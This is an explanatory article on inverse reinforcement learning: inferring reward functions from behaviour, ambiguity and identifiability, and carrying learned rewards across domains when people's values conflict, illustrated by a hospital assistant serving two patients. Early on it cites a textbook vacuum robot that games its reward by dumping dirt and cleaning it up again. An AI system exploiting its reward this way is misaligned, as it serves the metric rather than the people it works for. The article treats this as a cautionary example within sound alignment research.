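# Inverse reinforcement learning across many domains when people's values conflict

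## One learned reward, many domains, people who disagree

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person values from how they behave. These methods take a record of choices, such as the routes a driver took, and a model of how choices follow from values. They produce a reward function, which assigns each situation and action a number for how good it is. A machine can then use that function to choose its own actions. The textbook case has one person and one task. Further difficulties arise when a single learned reward has to guide decisions in several settings for people who want different things.

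### Rewards, policies and how to infer them

IRL reverses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Both model a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. The model has a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function scores each step, and a discount factor below one makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in each state. In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function and the program searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. An IRL program instead starts from a policy, or from samples of behaviour, and searches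 for the reward function.

Some tasks come with a ready-made reward. In chess, it is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Few everyday tasks have such a reward, and a plausible guess can go badly wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

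Even a sound guess at a reward function tends to be incomplete. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car joining a congested motorway. A designer could give it +1 for an action that brings its speed closer to that of nearby traffic and −1 for the opposite. This captures one aspect of a good merge but leaves out the distance to the cars in front and behind, which needs further tuning. Recordings of real drivers on entry ramps contain evidence of all these trade-offs.

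Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem to machine-learning researchers in three pages. One motive was scientific, since a computational model of human or animal behaviour needs a reward function, and people and animals have no visible one. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) mention foraging bees and songbirds. Another motive was practical, since a machine might learn a skill from a demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour serves as the evidence. In addition, an observer often knows what someone is weighing, such as speed against cost, but not how much each counts. Two years later Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms and warned that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rudolf Kálmán had posed a version of the problem for control systems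 in 1964, and economists have long estimated preferences from sequences of choices, using methods that Rawat and Rust show to be mathematically close to IRL.

Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), gave a reason to infer a person's reward function instead of copying what the person does: the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A copied policy is suited to the conditions in which the program learned it. If the road becomes more slippery, the old steering habits may be useless, but the driver still wants to avoid a skid. Arora and Doshi make this argument in general form, and it is the main reason to expect that one learned reward could serve in many domains, a domain being a setting with its own situations, actions and consequences. But they consider fairly mild changes, such as a little more noise or some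 additional states, and the differences between a motorway and a hospital ward are much larger.

Researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured quantities such as safety or privacy:

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a)

Here φ is the amount of a feature that action a yields in state s, and w is the weight on that feature. A feature's count is its total over a whole course of behaviour, and the value of that course is the sum of each feature's count times its weight. Two people can therefore agree on what each policy will bring and still rank the policies differently, because their weights differ.

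The reward models used to train language models draw on a related kind of evidence. Developers show people two outputs, ask which is better and train a network to predict the answers. The usual assumption is that the chance of preferring A to B depends on the gap between their rewards:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Rawat and Rust explain that the same formula, extended to any number of options, appears in much of IRL and in the economists' models. A comparison can be seen as a single choice between two options, and a demonstration as a long series of choices among many. Unlike demonstrations, comparisons don't require the person to be able to perform the task. In The Gradient's example of a simulated figure learning to run, anyone can see whether it runs properly, but almost nobody could specify the right control sequence. But both kinds of data raise the same problem when the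 people who provide them disagree.

How much of a person's values a system has to infer depends on its job. Paul Christiano's *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* describes two ends of a range. An ambitious learner would understand someone's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them after that person's death. A narrow learner infers immediate subgoals, such as that the user wants an appointment on Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone. Christiano says the ambitious project has a natural theoretical appeal, but that it needs answers to questions people are themselves unsure about and has to extend those answers to unfamiliar matters such as population ethics and future technologies. For a hospital system that only watches patients at night, learning one trade-off could be enough. If it also handled their records and visitors, it would have to know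 more about the patients' values, though still far less than the ambitious learner.

### Ana, Ben and the hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital assistant serves two patients. Ana gives safety a weight of 0.8 and privacy a weight of 0.2, and Ben does the reverse. At night, the assistant can watch closely, stay out of the room, or compromise, perhaps with a sensor that registers movement but records no images. Each option provides some amount of safety and privacy, and a patient's score for it is the weighted sum of the two. Close watching, for instance, provides 10 units of safety and 0 of privacy, so Ana's score for it is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

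| Course | Safety | Privacy | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch closely | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Ana and Ben agree about what each course would do for safety and privacy. They differ only in how much they care about the two, yet each one's first choice is the other's last. Neither would choose the compromise on their own. A patient deciding alone would choose it only with a safety weight between 0.4 and 0.6, since above 0.6 close watching scores more than 6 and below 0.4 staying out does. An observer who saw Ana choose close watching could therefore conclude that her safety weight is at least 0.6, but not that it is 0.8. If Ana's answers to comparisons followed the formula given earlier, with these scores as rewards, she would prefer close watching to the compromise about 88 times in 100.

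Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a similar example with one person. A robot makes office supplies for someone whose relative preference for paperclips over staples is a number θ between 0 and 1. The robot can produce 90 of either item or 50 of each, and the reward is θ times the number of paperclips plus (1 − θ) times the number of staples. Once the robot has a good estimate of θ, it should make 90 paperclips if θ is above 5/9, 90 staples if θ is below 4/9, and 50 of each in between. With Ana and Ben, the assistant has two numbers to estimate, and knowing both exactly would still not determine what it should do.

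Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also argue that a robot should serve a person's reward without adopting it. A robot that sees someone reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to want coffee itself. Similarly, the hospital assistant has no stake of its own in safety or privacy. Those stakes belong to its stakeholders, the people its decisions affect. They may include people who never demonstrated anything, such as a patient in the next bed who appears on Ana's camera.

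### Three places where values conflict

Ana and Ben's disagreement is a conflict between people, which early formal work mostly set aside. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), Hadfield-Menell described the models up to then as having one robot and one human. Even with just two humans, a system's designer and its user, someone has to decide how much the system should serve each of them, and he regarded this trade-off as an ethical question.

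Such conflicts arise in large applications whether or not anyone has modelled them. The largest published one that Rawat and Rust know of is in route planning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. For driving worldwide, the resulting routes exactly matched the driver's actual route in about half of the test trips, about 16 per cent more often than a baseline built from predicted travel time and hand-tuned penalties. All drivers in a region share one reward, so the model values a road the same way for a cautious driver and a hurried one. The team suggests personalisation for later work. A reward learned in one region did worse in others, which the team attributes to local preferences. However, roads also differ between regions,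 and the test does not separate their effect from that of preferences.

Values can also conflict within one person. Christiano observes that people often give inconsistent answers to simple questions, such as how to balance their own welfare against other people's, or what they really want to pursue against what they enjoy in the moment. He doubts that there is a "unified notion" of what a person wants in many of these cases. Ana might ask to be watched closely when she is admitted, then cover the camera at two in the morning. A program that assumes her weights are fixed has to treat one of these acts as a mistake or settle on intermediate weights that don't describe her at either time.

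The same value can also require conflicting behaviour in two domains. At night, respecting Ben's privacy means keeping out of his room. During visiting hours, it may mean staying at his door to turn people away. Ben's weight on privacy is 0.8 in both cases, but the value's grounding changes. The grounding is what "privacy" means in a given domain, expressed as a score for each course of behaviour. A system that had learned from quiet nights that privacy means the assistant's absence would behave wrongly once visitors arrived.

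*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 172 articles and describes the human side of this problem. Guidelines tend to name values vaguely, so developers have to interpret them for the system at hand, and different interpretations may cause a value to be realised inconsistently across contexts. The review's proposed definition of value alignment includes diverse contexts and the conflicting demands of different groups, so Ben's visitors and his disagreement with Ana are both part of the same problem.

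### What "ethically consistent" can mean

It seems natural to require that an assistant working under such conflicts at least be consistent, but consistency can mean several things. It can mean using the same value weights everywhere, so that Ana's safety counts for 0.8 at night, in the handling of her records and when she has visitors. It can also mean using the same aggregation rule everywhere, which is the method, such as a majority vote, for turning several people's scores or rankings into one collective choice. A third meaning is treating like cases alike, so that two situations that match in every respect that matters get the same decision. Finally, it can mean that the assistant may change a plan because it has learned something, but not merely because the time has come to carry it out.

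An assistant can meet some of these demands and fail others. Suppose each ward chooses a single monitoring policy by majority vote. On a ward with two patients like Ana and one like Ben, the assistant watches everyone closely. If the numbers are reversed, it leaves everyone alone. Both wards use the same aggregation rule, but a patient with Ben's weights is watched on one and left alone on the other. This violates the demand to treat like cases alike unless the other patients' wishes are a relevant difference between the cases, and the aggregation rule doesn't determine whether they are.

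Constant weights do not guarantee equal treatment either. If the engineers on one ward give close watching a privacy score of 0, and those on another give the same camera in the same position a score of 5, Ben's total for close watching rises from 2 to 6. The option he ranked last now ties with the compromise, although neither his weights nor the camera has changed. It is also doubtful that weights should always be constant. Ana may want safety to count for 0.8 in the week after heart surgery and for much less when choosing who may visit her. An assistant that used the same weight for both decisions would be consistent but would misread what she wants.

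The assistant can regularly reverse its plans even if it treats like cases alike and uses one set of weights and one rule throughout. At 9 p.m. it plans to look in on Ben at 3 a.m. At 3 a.m. it has learned nothing new, but disturbing him is now immediate and counts for more than it did from six hours away, so the assistant stays out. The same reversal can happen every night, and with every patient like Ben.

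## Inferring a reward from behaviour

The hospital assistant has to learn Ana's values from what she does at night on one ward before it can weigh them against Ben's. Even the conclusion that her safety weight is at least 0.6 follows only if she picked the best option by her own values, which people often fail to do. To narrow the range of possible weights, an IRL program needs data on more of her choices and an assumption about how often, and by how much, she departs from her best option.

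### Maximum entropy IRL

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied what became a standard assumption. It applies the formula given earlier for comparisons to trajectories, which are complete courses of behaviour, such as a drive from start to destination. The probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(ζ) = e^(w·f(ζ)) / Z

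Here ζ is the trajectory, f(ζ) its feature counts and w the weights. Z is the sum of the same exponential over all available trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce a demonstrator's average feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. This distribution makes some trajectories more probable than others only as far as matching the counts requires, and it always has the exponential form.

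To see how the fitting works, treat each of Ana's nights as a trajectory with one choice, and suppose she behaves exactly as the model predicts for weights of 0.8 and 0.2. In the long run she chooses close watching on 87.9 per cent of nights, the compromise on 11.9 per cent and an empty room on 0.2 per cent. Her nightly average is 9.50 units of safety and 0.74 of privacy. A program that knows only these averages can recover her weights:

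1. It starts with both weights at 0. All three courses are then equally likely, and the predicted average is 5.33 units of each feature.
2. It subtracts the predicted averages from the observed ones, which gives +4.17 for safety and −4.60 for privacy. These differences are the gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights most improves the fit.
3. It raises the safety weight, lowers the privacy weight, predicts again and repeats until the differences vanish, which happens at 0.8 and 0.2.

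At that point the expected feature counts equal the observed ones. If Ana's real reward is a weighted sum of these features, a policy with the same counts earns the same reward as her own behaviour, whatever the weights are.

The number of trajectories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a program cannot list them all in longer tasks. Ziebart and colleagues work backwards from the possible end states to find the probability of each action in each state. They work forwards from the start to find how often each state occurs, which gives the expected counts. When actions have random outcomes, their formula is an approximation that assumes randomness has little effect on what people do.

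"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" reports a test of the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 22 features for types of road and turn. On 7,403 trips held back from the fitting, the model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's own, against 72.4 per cent for a prediction based on travel time. A rival model that applied the exponential to each turn separately, rather than to whole routes, reached 77.3 per cent. A known flaw of that rival is that if three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn, it gives the third route half the probability, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route a third. These results show that the fitted weights predict routes well, but they don't show that the weights are what the drivers value.

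### What behaviour leaves undetermined

The model gave a single set of weights for Ana because it includes several assumptions that her behaviour does not determine. If an observer assumes only that she acts optimally, a reward of zero for everything explains any choice she makes, since no course is better than another. The maximum entropy model rules out a zero reward in her case because her choices do not fit its prediction that she would choose each course a third of the time.

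Other ambiguities remain. Adding 100 to each of Ana's scores changes neither her ranking of the courses nor their probabilities. Adding a constant at every step also changes nothing if all trajectories have the same number of steps. The constant matters for taxi routes, which vary in their number of road segments. Ziebart and colleagues' model learned a fixed penalty of 1.4 seconds per segment, which counts against routes made up of many short roads.

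Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the best course unchanged. It changes the probabilities in the exponential formula, but an observer can cancel the change by assuming a different amount of randomness. In the general version of the formula, the probability of a course is proportional to e^(βR), where a higher β means more reliable choices. Scores of 8, 2 and 6 with β = 1 give the same predictions as scores of 80, 20 and 60 with β = 0.1. Ana passes over close watching on about one night in eight, which could mean that she has mild wishes and chooses carefully, or that she has strong wishes and chooses carelessly. The observer therefore has to assume the size of her reward, and that assumption becomes a question of fairness once the assistant adds Ana's reward to Ben's.

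A less obvious ambiguity is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add a bonus to each move from s to a next state s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose a nurse walks from the desk through a corridor to Ana's room, with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 5 for the corridor and 0 for the desk and the room. Entering the corridor earns a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Leaving it for the room brings a penalty of 5, which the discount for one step reduces to 4.5, so the two cancel. They also cancel if the nurse lingers in the corridor before going in. In general, the total bonus on any path is −Φ of the starting state, because each later potential is added once and subtracted once. Every path from the same start therefore shifts by the same amount, and their ranking doesn't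 change. From the nurse's walk alone, nobody could tell whether corridors have a value of their own, and a program that had stored the bonuses by state and action could go wrong in a building with a different layout.

### Values or mistakes

An observer could remove much of this ambiguity by watching a perfectly rational person act in enough different environments, though constants and scale would remain ambiguous. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a person who makes mistakes poses a harder problem. They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, errors and biases. To give the observer every advantage, they assume it already knows the environment and the person's complete policy.

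Even then, any reward function at all fits the policy. The proof takes one line: pair the reward with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the policy in question. Some of the pairs that fit Ana's behaviour look like this:

| Reward | Planner | What this would mean about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Zero for everything | Follows a fixed script | She cares about nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest immediate reward | She never makes a mistake |
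| −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest immediate reward | She is always wrong |
| Her true reward with the sign reversed | Her true planner, reversed to match | She wants the opposite of what she seems to want, and plans badly enough never to get it |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, so no further observation of Ana can show which is correct. An assistant that acted on the last reward would work against her. Armstrong and Mindermann add a bound from earlier work on corrupted rewards. For any policy the assistant adopts, at least one reward that fits the evidence would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

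When several theories fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate Ana's policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy. The first three pairs in the table add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are about as short as a pair can be. The fourth adds two minus signs to the true pair, so we cannot use simplicity to tell Ana's reward from its opposite.

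Their remaining step is the conjecture that a sensible account of Ana, one that agrees with human judgement about which of her acts were mistakes, is longer than the degenerate ones. Such an account would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can sway what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This evidence is suggestive, and the theory requires a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no agreed definition. The result about reversed signs also requires such a language, but it doesn't depend on the conjecture.

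A critic could object that the same argument applies to physicists, who have had some success in dividing what they observe into two unseen parts, laws and starting conditions. But a physicist can usually work with either of two divisions that predict the same observations. The assistant can't, because it has to act on Ana's reward without her planner, and the four rewards in the table call for different actions.

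The practical reply is to make assumptions about human error. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend this themselves and call such premises normative assumptions, because observation alone cannot supply them. They cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever is immediate. If the model includes that bias, Ana's covering the camera at two in the morning need not lower its estimate of how much she values safety. Other researchers start with a planner that makes only random errors and adjust it to fit someone whose errors are systematic. People also infer each other's motives from behaviour, and they often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. However, a wrong assumption can make a program confident about the wrong reward.

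Other kinds of evidence help only with further assumptions. The assistant could ask Ana whether covering the camera was a mistake. It would then have to assume that her answer reflects her values better than her act did, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite findings that people's reports of their values change with the order of the questions. In a comment on a forum post by Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the human brain would not help without a rule for inferring beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

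### Keeping every reward that fits

Instead of modelling the form of people's errors, an observer can put a limit on their size. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for one number per demonstrator, a declared suboptimality ε. It is the most that the person's behaviour can fall short of the best possible behaviour under the true reward. A candidate reward R survives if it satisfies

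(best attainable total under R) − (demonstrator's total under R) ≤ ε

The feasible reward set contains all the rewards that meet the condition. Once the observer knows how often the demonstrator takes each action in each state, the demonstrator's total is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, as is the total of any other policy. The condition is therefore a collection of linear inequalities, which standard software can handle. To give ε a definite meaning, the team requires the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one over all states and actions, so the scale is again a convention.

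The hospital example shows the effect of ε, using the points in the earlier table. If Ana always chooses close watching and makes no mistakes, her safety weight is at least 0.6. If she may be 1 point short of her best option, it is at least 0.5, and if she may be 2 points short, at least 0.4.

With several demonstrators, the method keeps only the rewards that satisfy every constraint, so more data can never enlarge the set of surviving rewards. A new demonstrator shrinks the set exactly when some reward in it puts that person's shortfall above their declared ε. This happens, for instance, when the person has a small enough ε and spends enough time on states and actions that no earlier demonstrator visited.

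Kim and colleagues prove two theorems about how close the set comes to the rewards that make the truly optimal policy optimal. They measure the gap as the most that this policy falls short of optimal under any reward still in the set. The first theorem covers good demonstrators. For any weighted mixture of them, the gap is at most the mixture's average ε plus the difference between its pattern of visits and the optimal one.

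Under the second theorem, a finite number of demonstrators is enough, even if none is close to optimal, provided that together they expose every seriously wrong reward. If a demonstrator's real shortfall under some correct reward is already close to the declared limit, switching to a wrong reward can push the shortfall over the limit, which eliminates that reward. But the declared limits have to be nearly exact, so someone has to know quite precisely how bad each demonstrator is.

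Maximum entropy IRL can fail even when the first theorem guarantees a small gap. Kim and colleagues' counterexample has two actions. One demonstrator almost always takes the better action, and many others always take the worse one. If there are enough of these others, the maximum entropy fit favours the worse action. These demonstrators don't affect the feasible set, because their declared ε of 1 permits any behaviour.

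The team tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that can shorten the route to a goal. In one experiment, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth knew them all and was optimal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.428 to 0.002, compared with 0.594 to 0.330 for maximum entropy IRL. In the other experiment, each demonstrator knew only one portal, different from everyone else's, and none came near the optimum. The shortfall still fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for maximum entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

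Another experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic problems that require a chain of calls to five tools. Each of five artificial demonstrators used one tool correctly and got the rest wrong. The researchers then checked how often the learned scores ranked a correct chain above one with at most one error. The feasible-set method did so 63.7 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2 per cent with all five. Maximum entropy IRL averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that a constant reward would get.

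The researchers designed the gaps in these demonstrators' knowledge. With real people, ε may be unknown. For such cases, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous value and lowering it while watching how well the constraints hold. ε is then a setting of the program, and the guarantees apply only if the chosen value happens to be right.

### When no single reward fits

The guarantees also assume that one true reward lies behind all the data and satisfies every declared limit. Kim and colleagues' demonstrators differ in skill. The paper doesn't examine demonstrators who want different things, as Ana and Ben do, so what follows is an inference from its definitions.

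The basic method can never produce an empty intersection, however much people disagree, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so satisfies all the constraints. An empty intersection can signal disagreement only if the observer excludes constant rewards. Kim and colleagues allow extra constraints under which one demonstrator must outperform another by a given margin. If Ana's data required close watching to beat an empty room and Ben's required the reverse, no reward could satisfy both. The observer can also exclude constant rewards by requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of safety and privacy, with weights that add up to one.

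Suppose the observer does the latter and looks for a single safety weight w that fits both patients. Ana always chooses close watching and Ben always chooses an empty room, and each choice may score up to ε points below the best option. For ε between 0 and 2, w must be at least (6 − ε)/10 to fit Ana's choices and at most (4 + ε)/10 to fit Ben's. No weight fits both patients if ε is below 1, and only w = 0.5 does if ε is exactly 1.

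An empty set at ε = 0.5 would show that at least one premise is false. The patients may not share a reward, one of them may make larger mistakes than declared, or the table may misstate what the courses provide. Separate evidence of the patients' skill at choosing could help identify the false premise. If both reliably choose well when safety and privacy don't conflict, an error of a full point is unlikely, and real disagreement becomes the better explanation.

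A non-empty set does not prove agreement. With ε = 1, the program would return a weight of 0.5 without any warning, and the assistant would adopt the compromise as if both patients had wanted it but failed to ask for it. Gradually lowering ε would at least show how large an error the assumption of a shared reward requires, which here is 1 point out of the 6 that the compromise provides.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

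So far Ana has known what she wants, even if she hasn't always acted on it. But on her first nights in hospital, she may not yet know how it feels to sleep under a camera. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone make this kind of discovery. The person has a fixed reward function and learns about it from the rewards they receive, while the observer sees only their actions. What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns, and the paper proves results for two models of that learning.

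In one model the learner has "no regret", which means that their average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then identify good actions by predicting that the best action is the one the learner took last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is a single repeated decision, this rule's total loss exceeds the learner's by at most 1. But no rule can be sure of recovering the rest of the reward function. A person who takes the same action every time has no regret if the other actions are worthless, but also if they are just as good, so an observer who sees only that action can never tell which is true.

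The other model uses the exponential formula from earlier in this section. The learner chooses according to their current estimates of the rewards, which become more accurate over time. Here the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards as well. It counts how often the learner has taken each action, takes logarithms to reverse the exponential, and divides by β. Early mistakes matter less as the record grows, and the observer's average error tends to zero if the learner improves fast enough and keeps taking every action often enough. The error bound is loose for actions the learner seldom takes, such as Ana's choice of an empty room on 0.2 per cent of nights. The observer must also know β. From Ana's long-run choices it would conclude that close watching is worth 2 points more than the compromise if β is 1, but 1 point more if β is 2.

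Abdel Sadek and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the exponential model ignores the limits of human reasoning. Their negative result is still relevant to any patient who quickly settles on one option. If Ana chose close watching every night from the start, the assistant could serve her well while the camera worked. If the camera broke, the assistant couldn't tell from her record whether she would prefer the movement sensor or being left alone.

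## Carrying a learned reward into a new domain

A broken camera removes one of Ana's options, but a move from night monitoring to visiting hours changes far more, and the assistant would have to predict choices it has never seen her make. Economists face the same task when they study car taxes in Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied so little that past behaviour provides almost no evidence about the effect of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated what Danish car owners prefer and then computed how they would act under other taxes. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions. Such a forecast depends on having the right preferences, and a wrong reward function can still reproduce today's behaviour perfectly.

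### Two doors, two buildings

Potential shaping, the bonus that cancels out along every path, is enough to cause the problem. Suppose a person chooses once between two doors. Door a earns a reward of 1 and leads to room X, while door b earns 0 and leads to room Y. The person then stays in that room for ever and earns nothing more. The discount factor is 0.9. Now give room Y a potential of 10 and everything else a potential of 0, and store the shaped rewards in a table:

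| Step | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take door a | 1 | 1 |
| Take door b | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Spend a step in X | 0 | 0 |
| Spend a step in Y | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 |

In this building, the two reward functions give each door the same value. Door a is worth 1 under both. Under the shaped reward, door b earns 9 and then loses 1 at every later step. With discounting, these losses add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, so door b is worth 0 under both.

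In a second building, the doors look the same but the rooms behind them are swapped. The true reward is for using a door, so door a is still worth 1 and door b is still worth 0. According to the table, however, door a is worth 1 and room Y behind it is worth −9, for a total of −8, while door b is worth 9 and room X behind it is worth 0. A program that relies on the table will choose door b, even though the table explained every choice in the first building.

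The 9 for door b includes a reward for entering room Y, but door b no longer leads there. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) make the general point in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a shaped reward stored by state and action has the old destinations built into it. A potential much smaller than 10 can cause the same error. If the potential is v, the table's values in the second building are 1 − 0.9v for door a and 0.9v for door b, so the program chooses wrongly whenever v is above about 0.56. Behaviour in the first building is compatible with any value of v.

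### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues try to remove the shaping during learning. Their method, adversarial IRL, trains a policy and a classifier against each other. The classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's steps from the policy's steps, and the policy earns more reward for steps that the classifier takes for the demonstrator's. For a step from state s to state s′, the classifier uses a score of this form:

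f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is a reward for being in a state, and h has the form of a potential function, so it can account for reward shaping. After training, the program keeps g and discards h.

If the true reward also depends only on the state, a state-only reward that reproduces optimal behaviour in one environment is guaranteed to equal the true reward up to a constant, and to give optimal behaviour however the transition probabilities change. The proof requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in a single step.

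The two-door example shows why the condition on the true reward matters. A state-only reward can explain the choice of door a in the first building by making each step in room X worth 1/9 more than a step in room Y, which adds up to 1 over time. In the second building, a program using this reward goes through door b, because that door now leads to X. This is correct only if the person liked the room rather than the door itself. Patients also care about some actions themselves, apart from where they lead. Ben may mind whether a nurse knocks before coming in, even if the nurse ends up in the same place either way.

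Where the condition holds, the restriction helps a great deal. In one of the paper's experiments, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy copied from the intact ant scored −58.8 and didn't move forward. A new policy trained on the learned state-only reward scored 130.3 by turning to face forwards and crawling on the hind legs, though this was still far below the 315.5 from training on the true reward. In a simulated maze with a moved wall, only the state-only version of adversarial IRL reached the goal consistently. With versions that also rewarded actions, the agent kept taking the old path, which was now blocked.

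Restricting the reward to depend only on states can also lower performance when the environment stays the same. A simulated running cheetah, tested in the environment where it had learned, scored 891.9 with the state-only reward and 1,839.8 with a reward that could also depend on actions.

### Watching the demonstrator in several environments

Watching the same person in the second building also exposes the faulty table. The table implies that door a is worth 1 − 1.8v more than door b there, but the true difference is 1. If choices follow the exponential formula and the observer knows β, the observer can work out the difference from how often the person chooses each door, and only v = 0 fits.

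Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) work out when observing experts in two environments is enough to recover their shared reward, in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which builds on a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao and colleagues. With one environment, an observer can assign any long-run value to each state and still find a reward that explains the policy, which leaves one free number per state. A second environment adds another free number per state, but the reward must be the same in both, which gives one equation for every pair of state and action. With |S| states, the observer can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of these equations are independent. This depends only on the transition probabilities and discount factors, so a designer could check it before collecting any demonstrations.

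The condition is often easy to meet in simulations. It held for all 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. On a grid of 100 squares, two demonstrators were enough when one's moves went astray 20 per cent of the time and the other's 40 per cent. Two demonstrators in the same environment were also enough if one discounted the future more than the other.

Demonstrations cannot reveal how much people value something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather or the stock market. Adding a bonus for sunny days to a reward changes no one's choices in any environment, so no number of demonstrators can show whether the bonus is real. This is harmless as long as nobody can affect the weather. But a hospital assistant might learn from nights when it could not affect noise in the corridor, and then work during visiting hours, when it can send noisy visitors away. How much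 the patients dislike noise would then matter, and their behaviour at night might not have revealed it.

Rolland and colleagues therefore also study a weaker goal than full recovery of the reward. A reward learned in two environments is guaranteed to work in a third if and only if watching a demonstrator there would add no further information about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushed the agent. The reward remained undetermined, as the theory predicts, but after four demonstrators with different winds, further ones added no information. A policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a wind pattern that none of the four had faced.

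Restricting the reward to a few known features also helps. In the team's model of a firm deciding how much to invest, an observer could not recover an unrestricted reward. Once the observer knew that the reward was a weighted sum of three quantities, including sales and investment, it could determine the weights exactly from two environments. This is encouraging for Ana's weights on safety and privacy, provided the two features mean the same thing in the new domain.

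These results treat a reward as either identified or not, and assume that the observer knows each demonstrator's policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) work with a finite number of demonstrations. They measure how different two environments are by the angles between the sets of reward changes that cannot be detected from behavior in each. They prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments give a reward that transfers to any transition probabilities, while demonstrations from a single environment guarantee transfer only to small changes in those probabilities.

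### The errors that remain

In practice, demonstrations are hard to collect and designers can use only the environments they have. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the program choose the environments in which it observes demonstrations. It first goes through the available environments in turn to roughly estimate the reward. It then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and matter for its decisions.

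Their bound on the loss in a new environment is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any of the old ones, so more data from the old environments cannot reduce it. For the hospital, demonstrations from one evening with visitors might therefore help more than demonstrations from another thousand quiet nights.

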